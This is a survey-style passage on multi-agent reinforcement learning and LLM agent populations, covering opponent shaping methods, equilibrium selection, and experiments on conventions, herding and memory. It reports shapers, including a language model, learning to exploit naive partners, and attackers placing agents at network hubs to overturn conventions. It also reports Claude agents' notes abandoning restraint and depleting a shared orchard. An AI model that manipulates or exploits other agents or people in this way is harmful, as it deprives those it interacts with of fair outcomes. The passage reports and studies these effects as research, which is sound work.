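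Reward randomisation, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2021, temporarily changes the game to find a better starting point for training. The trainer draws several sets of altered rewards, trains agents on each, tests the resulting policies in the original game and continues training from the best. Suppose the trainer replaces the lone stag hunter's reward with a random number between −5 and 5. Agents that start with a 50% chance of hunting stag learn to hunt stag whenever this number exceeds 2, which happens in 30% of the altered games. If the trainer draws ten such games, there is a 97% chance that agents learn to hunt stag in at least one. The pair keeps hunting stag when the original rewards return, because all-stag is still an equilibrium.

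Temporarily changing the rewards works only if the better outcome is stable under the original ones. Two agents that learn to cooperate in an altered one-shot prisoner's dilemma will defect again when the original rewards return. In larger games, the trainer may also have to try many altered rewards before finding one that leads to a better outcome. Because the basins of attraction under the original rewards haven't changed, later exploration can still move agents in a stag hunt back to hunting hare.

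### Who chooses the target?

All of these methods require someone to decide which outcome is better. In the climbing game, (A, A) has the highest reward, but A can be a poor choice with unfamiliar partners. If more than 27% of partners come from training runs that settled on B, and the rest play A, an agent gets a higher average reward from C than from A. A trainer who values robustness might therefore reject the policy with the highest reward in training.

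Welfare and fairness can also conflict. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents divide a prize. The first values its share, x, at x, while the second values its share, 1 − x, at √(1 − x), so small shares are worth relatively more to the second. Maximising the sum of the two values gives the first agent 75% of the prize, maximising their product gives it 67%, and maximising the smaller value gives it 62%. Improving the learning algorithm doesn't determine which division is right.

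The outcome may matter most to people outside the game. In the pricing game, a rule that maximises the agents' total reward would select the monopoly price, so customers would pay more.

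## Steering the outcome by shaping the other learners

A trainer who controls only one agent cannot set the other agents' exploration, update rules or rewards, but can still influence what they learn, because their experience depends partly on how the controlled agent behaves. In opponent shaping, an agent's updates account for how its policy changes what the others will learn. The "opponent" can be any other learner, including one with the same interests.

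### The extra term in the gradient

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, LOLA for short. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, which this literature calls a naive learner, follows ∇₁V₁ as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent expects its partner to take one naive learning step of size η,

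Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

and tries to raise the return it will get after that step. For a small step, this return is about

V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

The partner's step depends on θ₁, because the partner's payoffs do. Differentiating through that dependence gives the direction in which a LOLA agent moves:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂)(∇₂V₁)

The first part is the naive gradient. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy affects the agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Foerster and colleagues left out one more term of the full derivative, for the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂V₁.

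In the stag hunt, let x be the agent's probability of hunting stag and y its partner's. The agent's expected payoff is 4xy + 3(1 − x), so its slope in y is 4x. The slope of the partner's payoff in y is 4x − 3, which rises by 4 for each unit of x. The extra term is therefore η × 4 × 4x, or 16ηx. With a look-ahead step of η = 0.05, two agents that shape each other follow

dx/dt = 4y − 3 + 0.8x
dy/dt = 4x − 3 + 0.8y

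Adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = 4.8(x + y) − 6, so the sum of the two probabilities grows if it starts above 1.25, compared with 1.5 under plain gradient ascent. The stag basin is a triangle with legs of length 0.75 instead of 0.5, and it covers 28.1% of starting points instead of 12.5%. If only one agent shapes the other, the basin covers about 21%.

A larger look-ahead step η moves the separatrix further. For two shapers it is the line x + y = 6/(4 + 16η), so once η exceeds 1/8, agents that start by choosing at random learn to hunt stag. But no value of η changes the behavior of a pair that already hunts hare, because the extra term is zero at all-hare, where an agent that never hunts stag gains nothing from a partner that does.

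### Why a dilemma needs memory

In a single-round dilemma, the extra term doesn't help. For example, in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma, each agent can pay c to give its partner a larger amount b. If the agent pays with probability x and its partner pays with probability y, the partner's expected payoff is bx − cy. The slope of this payoff in y is −c for every x, so the agent cannot affect what its partner learns, and the extra term vanishes.

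With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extra shaping term pushes the agent slightly further towards defection. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so an agent that cooperates strengthens its partner's reason to defect.

An agent can shape a dilemma only if its policy responds to past play. In the repeated donation game, suppose it pays with probability p if its partner has just paid and with probability q if its partner hasn't, while the partner pays with probability y in every round. After the first round, the partner's average payoff is

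b[q + (p − q)y] − cy

The slope in y is now b(p − q) − c, so the agent can make cooperating more attractive to its partner by raising p or lowering q. With b = 2, c = 1 and p = q = y = 1/2, the naive gradient lowers both p and q at a rate of 1/2. The extra term adds 4η to p's rate of change and subtracts 4η from q's. If η is above 1/8, p rises while q falls, and the agent moves towards tit-for-tat.

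Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated dilemma with these values of b and c. They subtracted 2 from every payoff, so mutual cooperation earned −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Each agent remembered one round, and the discount factor was 0.96. At the end of 50 training runs, naive learners earned −1.98 on average and LOLA agents −1.06. By the paper's measure, 81% of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat. That share fell to 66% when the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games.

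They also tried LOLA with neural networks in the Coin Game, where an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is in the partner's colour. Like the independent Q-learners in the similar Coins game, naive learners took both colours, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were in their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer their partner's parameters from its behaviour instead of reading them directly.

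### Shapers that overshoot

LOLA can drive agents away from an equilibrium they would otherwise keep. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show this with two cyclists on a tandem who face opposite directions. If x and y are the forces they apply, they try to minimise the losses

(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y

In the tandem game, two agents choose pedalling forces x and y. Both do better if their forces nearly cancel, but each would rather pedal forwards. Every pair with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and the two losses add up to zero. Two LOLA agents with a step size of 0.1 settle at x + y = 4/3, where their average loss is 4/9. Each pedals harder because it expects the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call arrogance.

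An older method, LookAhead, avoids this. The agent still predicts its partner's next step but treats it as something it cannot influence, which removes the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to a stable fixed point whenever it starts close enough to that point. However, it does not improve equilibrium selection in the stag hunt, where direct calculation shows that the separatrix is back at x + y = 1.5. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LookAhead agents mostly defect.

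Letcher and colleagues combined LOLA and LookAhead in Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which adjusts the weight of the shaping term at every step. The weight falls if shaping would turn the update against the LookAhead direction, and it shrinks towards zero where the naive gradients are small. SOS keeps LookAhead's guarantee of local convergence. In tests, it learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA and reached the equilibria of the tandem game.

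Another suspected cause of the overshooting was a false assumption. A LOLA agent expects a naive partner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. An agent could instead expect a LOLA partner, or a partner that expects a LOLA partner, and so on, but this sequence of corrections need not converge. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, trained two neural networks to produce updates f₁ and f₂ that are correct about each other. In terms of returns, the networks have to satisfy

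f₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)
f₂ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

where α is both the learning rate and the look-ahead step. In the tandem game with α = 1, LOLA missed these conditions by 128 on the paper's error measure and sixth-order LOLA by 131,072, while COLA's error was practically zero.

COLA converged for a wider range of look-ahead steps than LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it reached nearly the best total payoff without learning tit-for-tat. But Willi and colleagues proved that even agents with correct expectations can move away from stable fixed points, so the false assumption is not what causes LOLA's overshooting. They also showed that the equations can have more than one solution, although separate training runs usually found similar ones.

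### One policy, two different updates

The size of the stag basin depended on whether agents adjusted their probabilities directly or through a score, and what LOLA agents learn also depends on how their policies are parameterized. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Zhao, Grosse and colleagues trained LOLA agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of policy. Agents that stored one parameter for each situation learned tit-for-tat, while agents with neural networks often learned to defect unconditionally. Two networks with the same architecture and identical behaviour but different weights could have very different policies after a single LOLA update.

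This is a serious problem for an agent that can only observe its partner's behaviour, since many sets of weights fit the same behaviour and each implies a different prediction of what the partner will learn. The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures each step by how much it changes behaviour. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

return after the partner's update − β × (change in the agent's own behaviour)

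and expects its partner to solve a similar problem. Neither part depends on how the agents store their policies, so if each problem has a single solution, agents that behave identically receive identical updates. Solving the problem exactly is usually infeasible, and the practical versions take several gradient steps towards a solution. They reached reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA, including with neural networks and inferred partners.

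### Learning over many episodes

All of these methods consider only the partner's next update, but teaching a partner to cooperate may take hundreds of updates. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the whole learning process as a second game. A state of this second game consists of all the players' parameters, and a move is the policy that the shaper will use for the next episode (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025). The partner updates between episodes by its own rule. The shaper learns by trial and error which sequences of policies bring the most reward over all the episodes, so it doesn't need a formula for the partner's rule or its derivatives.

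M-FOS requires one agent to play and another to choose its policy, which is difficult to scale. A later method, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes. This lets the agent respond to the partner's last action and to how the partner's behaviour has changed over several episodes.

A separate group of methods returns to ordinary policy gradients and changes what they reward. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the partner favours actions with high estimated values, and trains the agent to influence those values instead of the partner's parameters. Its successor, Advantage Alignment, reduces this to one change in the policy gradient. An action's advantage A is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average from the same state. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*,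 give the modified advantage of agent i at time t as

A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [ Σₖ γ^(t−k) Aᵢ(k) ] Aⱼ(t)

where j runs over the other agents, k runs over earlier times and β sets the strength of shaping. If recent play has gone better than expected for the agent, the bracket is positive and the agent favours actions that help the others. If recent play has gone worse than expected, it favours actions that hurt them.

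Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its only partner. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 2 = 2.24, so the agent learns to take the action. If it was −2, the modified advantage is −4.24, so the agent learns to avoid the action. The formula therefore reinforces reciprocity, and using it doesn't require predicting any agent's update.

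Duque and colleagues argue that the method also has an early bias towards cooperation. The advantages are computed from a value estimate that lags behind an improving policy, so early in training most outcomes look better than expected. The bracket is then positive on average, and each agent gives some weight to the others' advantages, much as if they shared rewards. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may already be in a cooperative basin. This argument requires rising returns, however. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, players who choose at random earn 2.25 on average and mutual defectors earn 1, so returns fall as agents learn to defect. By the same reasoning, the bias would then work against cooperation.

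They tested Advantage Alignment in InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. The default settings created hardly any social dilemma, so they made the spending 70 times as effective. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, even those whose investors were also rewarded for funding greener companies, and reached the same final climate risk with less spending. Agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did poorly once there were more than two companies and two investors. However, all the companies in the Advantage Alignment runs shared one set of parameters, as did all the investors. The results therefore come from a trainer controlling every agent and don't show what one agent can do to independent learners.

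### Update rules found by search

People designed all the update rules above, although COLA trains neural networks to satisfy an equation that people wrote. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for a rule automatically in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. In their method, DUOS, a neural network takes the record of each 20-round match as input and outputs how much to change the agent's probability of each action in each situation. The input includes the agent's payoffs and both players' actions, but not the partner's payoffs, policy or learning rule.

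The search adjusts this network to maximise the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches, which the agent begins with a random policy. At first, 40% of lifetimes are against a copy of the agent, 40% against naive learners and 20% against partners that almost always take the same action. Later rounds add opponents trained specifically to exploit the current rule. Adding these opponents reduced the rule's exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144.

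Lee and colleagues ran tournaments in five games. In the four simplest, each pairing played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches. The team rescaled the scores so that the best entrant in each game got 1 and the worst got 0. DUOS averaged 0.82, SHAPER 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and naive learners 0.39. The team excluded two strong competitors, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, because it could not reproduce their published results.

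The tournament also shows that the form of the rule matters. The Coin Game has too many situations to adjust one by one, so Lee and colleagues used a version of the rule that can only rescale an ordinary policy-gradient step. The search settled on a multiplier of about 1, which is plain policy gradient with no shaping.

### How far shaping moves the basins

Most of these studies report rewards, which don't show whether shaping changed the odds of reaching each equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues measured those odds directly. They used Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. It accounts for several future updates and adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning term covers the effect of an agent's current policy on its own later updates, and the peer-learning term covers its effect on the other agents' updates.

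At a Nash equilibrium each agent's own gradient is zero, so the own-learning term is also zero. The peer-learning term generally isn't, because an agent with nothing to gain from changing its own policy could still gain if the others changed theirs. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore expected the peer-learning term to determine which equilibrium the agents reach. They tested each term separately, with 100 runs per method in each game.

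| Update | Stag hunt runs ending in cooperation | Repeated prisoner's dilemma runs ending in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy gradient** | 27% | 8% |
| **With own-learning term only** | 27% | 8% |
| **With peer-learning term only** | 42% | 32% |
| **With both terms** | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term made no difference, and the gap between 32% and 37% is small enough to be chance. On an even grid of 441 starting points, the stag basin grew from 27.0% under policy gradient to 42.6% with both terms. Shaping moved 72 starting points into the stag basin, most of them close to the old separatrix, and moved none out. Policy gradient with steps of matching size still reached all-stag from only 27.2% of starts, so bigger steps do not explain the change. In a separate test, increasing the weight of the shaping correction from 0 to 5 raised that share from 29.8% to 62.8%.

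Shcherbinin and colleagues also proved that shaping enlarges the region from which learning is certain to converge, provided that, near the target equilibrium, the correction pulls towards it. They did not measure that condition directly, but in the stag hunt they checked the first update from every starting point on the grid, and the peer-learning term pointed broadly towards all-stag each time. In a game where that term pointed elsewhere, the same method could make the good outcome less likely.

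The peer-learning term doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can move the point where learning stops by an amount roughly proportional to the term's weight. Annealing addresses this by shaping first and then reducing the weight to zero. The agents then reach the original equilibrium, provided they are already in the region around it where ordinary policy gradient converges and they stay there. In 80 stag hunt runs per method, 31% reached cooperation with no shaping, 41% with constant shaping and 42.5% with annealing. The difference between constant shaping and annealing is too small to show a practical benefit, so the reason to anneal is the convergence guarantee.

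The results with neural networks were much weaker. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained agents on five tasks, with 25 runs per method. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked where neither cook can make soup alone, the median score was zero for every method. The peer-learning method had the highest average, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners, but one of its runs scored 117 and the other 24 averaged about 0.09.

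None of the 25 runs that switched shaping off partway through learned the cooking task. Annealing can preserve a good outcome only if the agents are already close to it, and switching at a fixed time didn't ensure that. On the other tasks the methods performed about equally, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with neural networks every method ended in mutual defection. The stag hunt shows that shaping can move a separatrix, but there is not yet good evidence that this method does so in large networks.

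### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the M-FOS approach to language models. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, by reinforcement learning as the copies played each other. Each model chose its action by producing one token, such as C or D. The naive learner received the last round as input and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper also received a running count of each joint outcome, and updated only after five episodes. It could therefore learn from the effect of its actions on four of its partner's updates, without access to the partner's weights.

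Garcia Segura and colleagues then had each trained pair play 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative shaper** | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

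In chicken and the stag hunt, the shaper determined which equilibrium the pair reached. Pairs of naive learners in chicken ended at one of the two pure equilibria, whereas the shaper always got the one it preferred. In the stag hunt, 90% of naive pairs hunted hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag. In the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation until mutual cooperation was its best outcome, and left the partner's rewards unchanged. The partner then learned to cooperate as well.

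A naive learner given a summary of the current episode failed to shape its partner, so extra information alone did not produce these results. The shaper also succeeded against partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But each shaping result comes from five runs with one small model and a fixed pair of actions, so it does not show how larger models would influence each other, or what would happen if they could negotiate.

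### Exploiting a naive learner

The outcomes in the first two rows of that table are not equilibria, so a forecaster who only listed the equilibria would not have predicted them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner earned 0.10 per round, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies, it lost nearly every round, although it could have broken even on average by choosing at random.

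The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly until almost all its moves were defections. The final test used fixed policies, so it doesn't show how long a partner that was still learning would have kept cooperating for such low rewards.

DUOS found a similar strategy without being instructed to exploit its partner. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment but froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on DUOS continuing to change its policy, which would not be clear from the final policies alone.

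DUOS reached 99.8% cooperation with a copy of itself by the end. Good behaviour between copies of an agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will act towards a simpler learner.

Shaping can benefit the naive learner too. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, two naive learners earned −1.99 each per round. When a naive learner was paired with a LOLA agent instead, it earned −1.54 and the LOLA agent earned −1.28. An agent did better with LOLA than with naive learning whichever rule its partner used, so developers have a reason to adopt LOLA even if nobody intends to exploit anyone.

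No-regret learning gives an agent some protection against a shaper. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret agent's long-run average payoff is at least 1 per round, which constant defection guarantees, so a shaper couldn't hold the agent's average at 0.10 indefinitely. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average and doesn't make cooperation more likely.

### When both agents shape

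Two shapers can cooperate with each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents do so and earn −1.04 each. Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that correctly expected its partner to use LOLA. It earned −1.17 and its partner −1.14, so neither gained from this correct expectation.

Shaping is more dangerous in Chicken, because each agent gains if the other learns to give way. In Lee and colleagues' version, both agents earn 3 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one goes straight, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Let x and y now be the first and second agents' probabilities of going straight. The naive gradient for the first agent is 1 − 2y, and LOLA adds 4η(1 + x), which is always positive. The game is symmetric, so shaping always pushes both agents towards going straight.

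If η is below 1/8, two agents that always crash will learn to stop crashing. Above 1/8, the extra term outweighs the penalty for crashing and they keep going straight, although either would earn more by swerving. Above 1/4, both agents' probabilities of going straight rise from every starting point, so a crash is the only outcome. Shaping has then removed both of the game's pure equilibria and replaced them with an outcome worse for both players.

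Lee and colleagues saw a similar conflict between more advanced shapers. SHAPER and M-FOS tended to go straight in chicken, and DUOS, which had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed. The naive learner came second of the seven entrants, ahead of DUOS, LOLA, POLA, SHAPER and M-FOS. Lee and colleagues suggest that SHAPER and M-FOS did badly because they had trained only against naive learners, which can be taught to swerve.

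### When the partner isn't learning

A shaper can also be wrong about whether its partner is learning at all. Suppose a LOLA agent with η = 0.05 plays the stag hunt with a partner whose policy is frozen at a 60% chance of hunting stag. Stag earns the agent 2.4 on average and hare earns 3, so the agent should hunt hare. But its update follows

dx/dt = 4 × 0.6 − 3 + 0.8x = 0.8x − 0.6

which is positive if x is above 0.75. If the agent starts at 0.8, it will learn to hunt stag every time and keep doing so, giving up 0.6 per round to teach a partner that cannot learn. A naive learner in the same position would switch to hare. Before adding a shaping term, a trainer should therefore check that the partner's behaviour changes in response to the agent's, and on what timescale.

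## Predicting how deployed language-model agents interact

Most of the learners described so far changed their policies by updating value estimates or network weights as they played, but most deployed language-model agents keep the same weights while they interact. Their behaviour changes with the text they receive, which includes the conversation so far, any notes they have stored and the instructions in their prompts. Over longer periods, developers also edit the prompts, switch to another model or retrain the old one.

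History can affect agents through any of these. *AgentGA* (2026), a study of coding agents, illustrates the effect of context with a schematic example. Two agents start with the same task and materials but happen to read different files first. Every later turn builds on the earlier ones, so the two can end up searching in different directions.

Many deployed agents also share a model, so their starting points are correlated. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents searched a grid for high payoffs. In the first round, 7,677 of 7,680 choices were the centre of the grid, and the groups then spent several rounds spreading out. Starting the agents at random positions raised their average payoff by 9.4 points. The structure of the agents' network had a clear effect on the results only with these random starts.

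### What carries over from the theory

The methods for listing outcomes also apply to language-model agents, because equilibria and sinks depend on the payoffs and the available policies, not on how the agents learn. The list may be incomplete, though, because a language model may keep doing what its training or prompt favours even when another action has a higher payoff. The Claude agent did this when it kept cleaning the river even though this lowered its own payoff.

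A deployed agent with fixed weights no longer updates by a learning rule, so the replicator basins, the step-size limits for chaos and Meylahn and Schäfer's formula don't apply to it. One language model's shaping of its partner also depended on the partner updating its weights. These results become relevant again if developers retrain agents on their own interactions.

Agents with fixed weights still adapt to what they read. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) tested which simple rule best describes this adaptation. Sixteen Gemini 2.0 Flash agents repeatedly chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched a neighbour's choice and losing 50 if they didn't. Fictitious play, which picks the best reply to partners' recent choices, predicted the agents' choices better than a rule that repeats whatever has earned the most. This suggests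 that best-reply models describe such agents better than Q-learning does. But the two rules often favour the same letter in this game, so the comparison needs repeating in games where they predict different choices.

Predictions about waiting times need the most care, because they assume that agents make mistakes independently. The earlier group of ten stag hunters with a 1% mistake rate took 8,800 rounds on average to leave all-stag. But copies of one model may all misread the same message. In the extreme case where all ten err in the same 1% of rounds, the group leaves either equilibrium after 100 rounds on average and spends half its time at each, so hare loses the long-run advantage it had when mistakes were independent. Real copies fall between independent and fully shared mistakes, since they read different contexts and their outputs are partly random.

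### Which convention wins

Agents that need to coordinate often face several equally good conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name, and both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents with ten names to choose from settled on one name, usually within about 15 rounds.

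Agents receive the same payoff whichever name they agree on, so no equilibrium is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant, and payoffs alone cannot predict which name they will choose. Yet agents settled on some names much more often than others, and the most common choices differed between models.

Testing single agents would not always have revealed a group's bias towards one convention. When Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, they picked M 56.3% of the time, because they did not treat the two letters alike after a mismatch. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, returned to M 85% of the time. When the order was reversed, the agent returned to Q only 45% of the time. Each agent that leans towards M makes M more likely to succeed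 for the agents it meets, until the whole group uses it.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) proves that even if a model of people matches every individual's action probabilities at every moment, the simulated group can behave differently from the real one. For example, two agents that each choose A half the time and B half the time will agree in about half of all rounds if they choose independently, but in every round if one copies the other.

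The four models in the naming experiments date from 2023 and 2024. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used slightly newer models (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and much larger groups. They took each model's probability of choosing each of two words, given its memory, from tables extracted in an earlier study, and did not query the models during the game. With five remembered interactions there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories, so simulating 100,000 agents takes little compute.

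One study tested eleven pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", on four types of network. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the agents settled on a shared word in every run. In 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs on every type of network and at every group size. For these agents, the model's bias therefore predicts the winning word better than the history of a particular run does.

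The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs, where changing the network changed which option usually won. When all agents could meet, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run in larger groups. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Chance mattered less in larger groups, so someone forecasting the behaviour of twenty agents should expect more variation between runs than in these large simulations.

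The network can also determine whether the agents agree. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement when any two could interact, but always did when each kept the same four neighbours. Reshuffling the neighbours before every interaction removed this effect, which shows that it depends on repeated contact with the same agents.

### Overturning a convention

Passaro and colleagues then added committed agents, which always use the rival word. In groups of 10,000, they measured the smallest share of committed agents that overturned an established convention in at least half of the runs. On the most uneven network, where a few hubs have many more neighbours than other agents, the median share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the positions with the fewest neighbours. An attacker who can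 place agents at the hubs therefore needs far fewer of them.

The share also depends on the model and on which word the group is using. The table gives medians for committed agents at random positions.

| Model | Preferred word, everyone can meet | Other word, everyone can meet | Preferred word, four neighbours each | Other word, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1** | 24% | 0.2% | 31% | 0.3% |
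| **GPT-4o** | 17% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| **QwQ-32B** | 44% | 23% | 42% | 7% |
| **Phi-4** | 29% | 26% | 13% | 10% |

For every model except Llama, a test in which any two agents can meet overstates how robust the convention would be among agents with few neighbours. The table leaves out some Llama cases in which the established word collapsed without any committed agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a similarly wide range in small groups, from 2% to 67% depending on the model. They describe the favoured convention as having a larger and deeper basin of attraction. Because the payoffs here are symmetric, the basin comes from how the model responds to its memories.

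### When early choices decide the outcome

History matters much more when agents can see a running total of earlier choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent in turn picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the researchers ran eight separate "worlds" of 720 agents with the current recommendation counts visible, and eight more that also listed the most recommended songs first. Another world showed no counts, to measure each song's own appeal.

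Random halves of the population produced nearly the same ranking without counts, but when counts were shown, worlds that started identical ended with different hits. For all 13 models, when the list was ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did. This resembles the lock-in in Arthur's model of technology adoption.

An early recommendation stays in the counts permanently, whereas a naming-game agent remembers only its last five interactions. This probably helps explain why history mattered more here, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

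In an older experiment with people, popularity moved back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the language models, it moved in either direction, and the average change was close to zero when the list was ordered by popularity. The comparison is rough because the people had a different task. More capable models produced less variation between worlds, so today's best models may herd less than these did. But each population used a single model, and the agents had nothing at stake and couldn't talk to each other.

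### The order of past events

*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents respond to the order of past events. Fifty GPT-5 agents decided whether to join an activity at a given price. Each agent valued joining at its own taste, a number from 0 to 49, plus β for every other agent that joined. Each agent forecast how many would join, and the researchers compared the forecasts with the equilibrium, in which everyone's forecast comes true.

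With β at 0.25 or 0.75, each price has only one equilibrium, so a group of perfectly rational agents would have no reason to consider past prices. The language-model agents still responded to them. The table gives the root-mean-square error of their forecasts, measured in participants, when they could remember the whole game.

| Price history | Error at β = 0.25 | Error at β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
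| **No history** | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| **Steadily rising** | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| **Steadily falling** | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| **Swings that grow** | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| **Swings that shrink** | 6.5 | 13.9 |

A steady trend helped the agents predict one another much more than swings did. At β = 0.75, the error was 9.1 for growing swings and 13.9 for shrinking swings, although both used the same six prices in opposite orders. Agents that remembered only the latest round did worse than those with no history, except when prices were rising.

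The evidence for path dependence is limited. The study analysed 7,800 forecasts, which is exactly 26 conditions times six prices times 50 agents. That implies one run per condition, so some of the differences between price histories could be chance. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and an agent's forecast may differ from what the group then does.

### Prompts inherited from earlier agents

Developers often build new agents from the prompts of successful old ones. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated this with groups of 12 agents. In each round, an agent could give away some of its resources, and the recipient got twice the amount given. After each generation, the better-performing half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Successful strategies spread as in replicator dynamics, but through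 text.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five groups of agents for ten generations with each of three models. All five GPT-4o groups became slightly less cooperative. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three groups became highly cooperative and two did not. The successful groups had given away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average in the first generation, and the unsuccessful ones 44% and 47%.

This looks like a separatrix between 47% and 50%, but five runs are too few to establish it. Even if early generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would have had the two lowest starting values one time in ten. A better test would start many groups on each side of the suspected boundary. The models are also two years old, and current ones may behave quite differently.

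A small founding group can also have a lasting effect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents inherited altered versions of existing agents' prompts. In the market condition that pushed the population towards using fewer tokens, the final population descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs, compared with none of the 10 runs without market selection.

### Memory and notes

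More memory can make agents less likely to agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 simulations on eight networks, giving each agent a memory of two, five or ten interactions. In networks with short paths between agents, pairs chose the same letter 99.6% of the time by the end with a memory of two, but only 85.2% with a memory of ten. Longer memories preserved letters that the rest of the group had abandoned.

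In tightly clustered networks, agents with a memory of ten settled after about 190 rounds, compared with 615 in networks with short paths. But the clusters often settled on different letters. A forecaster should therefore count lasting disagreement as a possible outcome, and shouldn't take a high matching rate between neighbours as proof that the whole group agrees.

Stored notes can also lead a group away from cooperation. When teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents played the apple-harvesting game of Guo and colleagues, the orchard lasted longest in the second round and ran out sooner in later rounds. From the third round on, the agents concluded in nearly all their notes that holding back was not worthwhile because others would take the apples. The models are current, but three seeds per model are too few to show how often this decline would happen.

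### Seeding a group with cooperative agents

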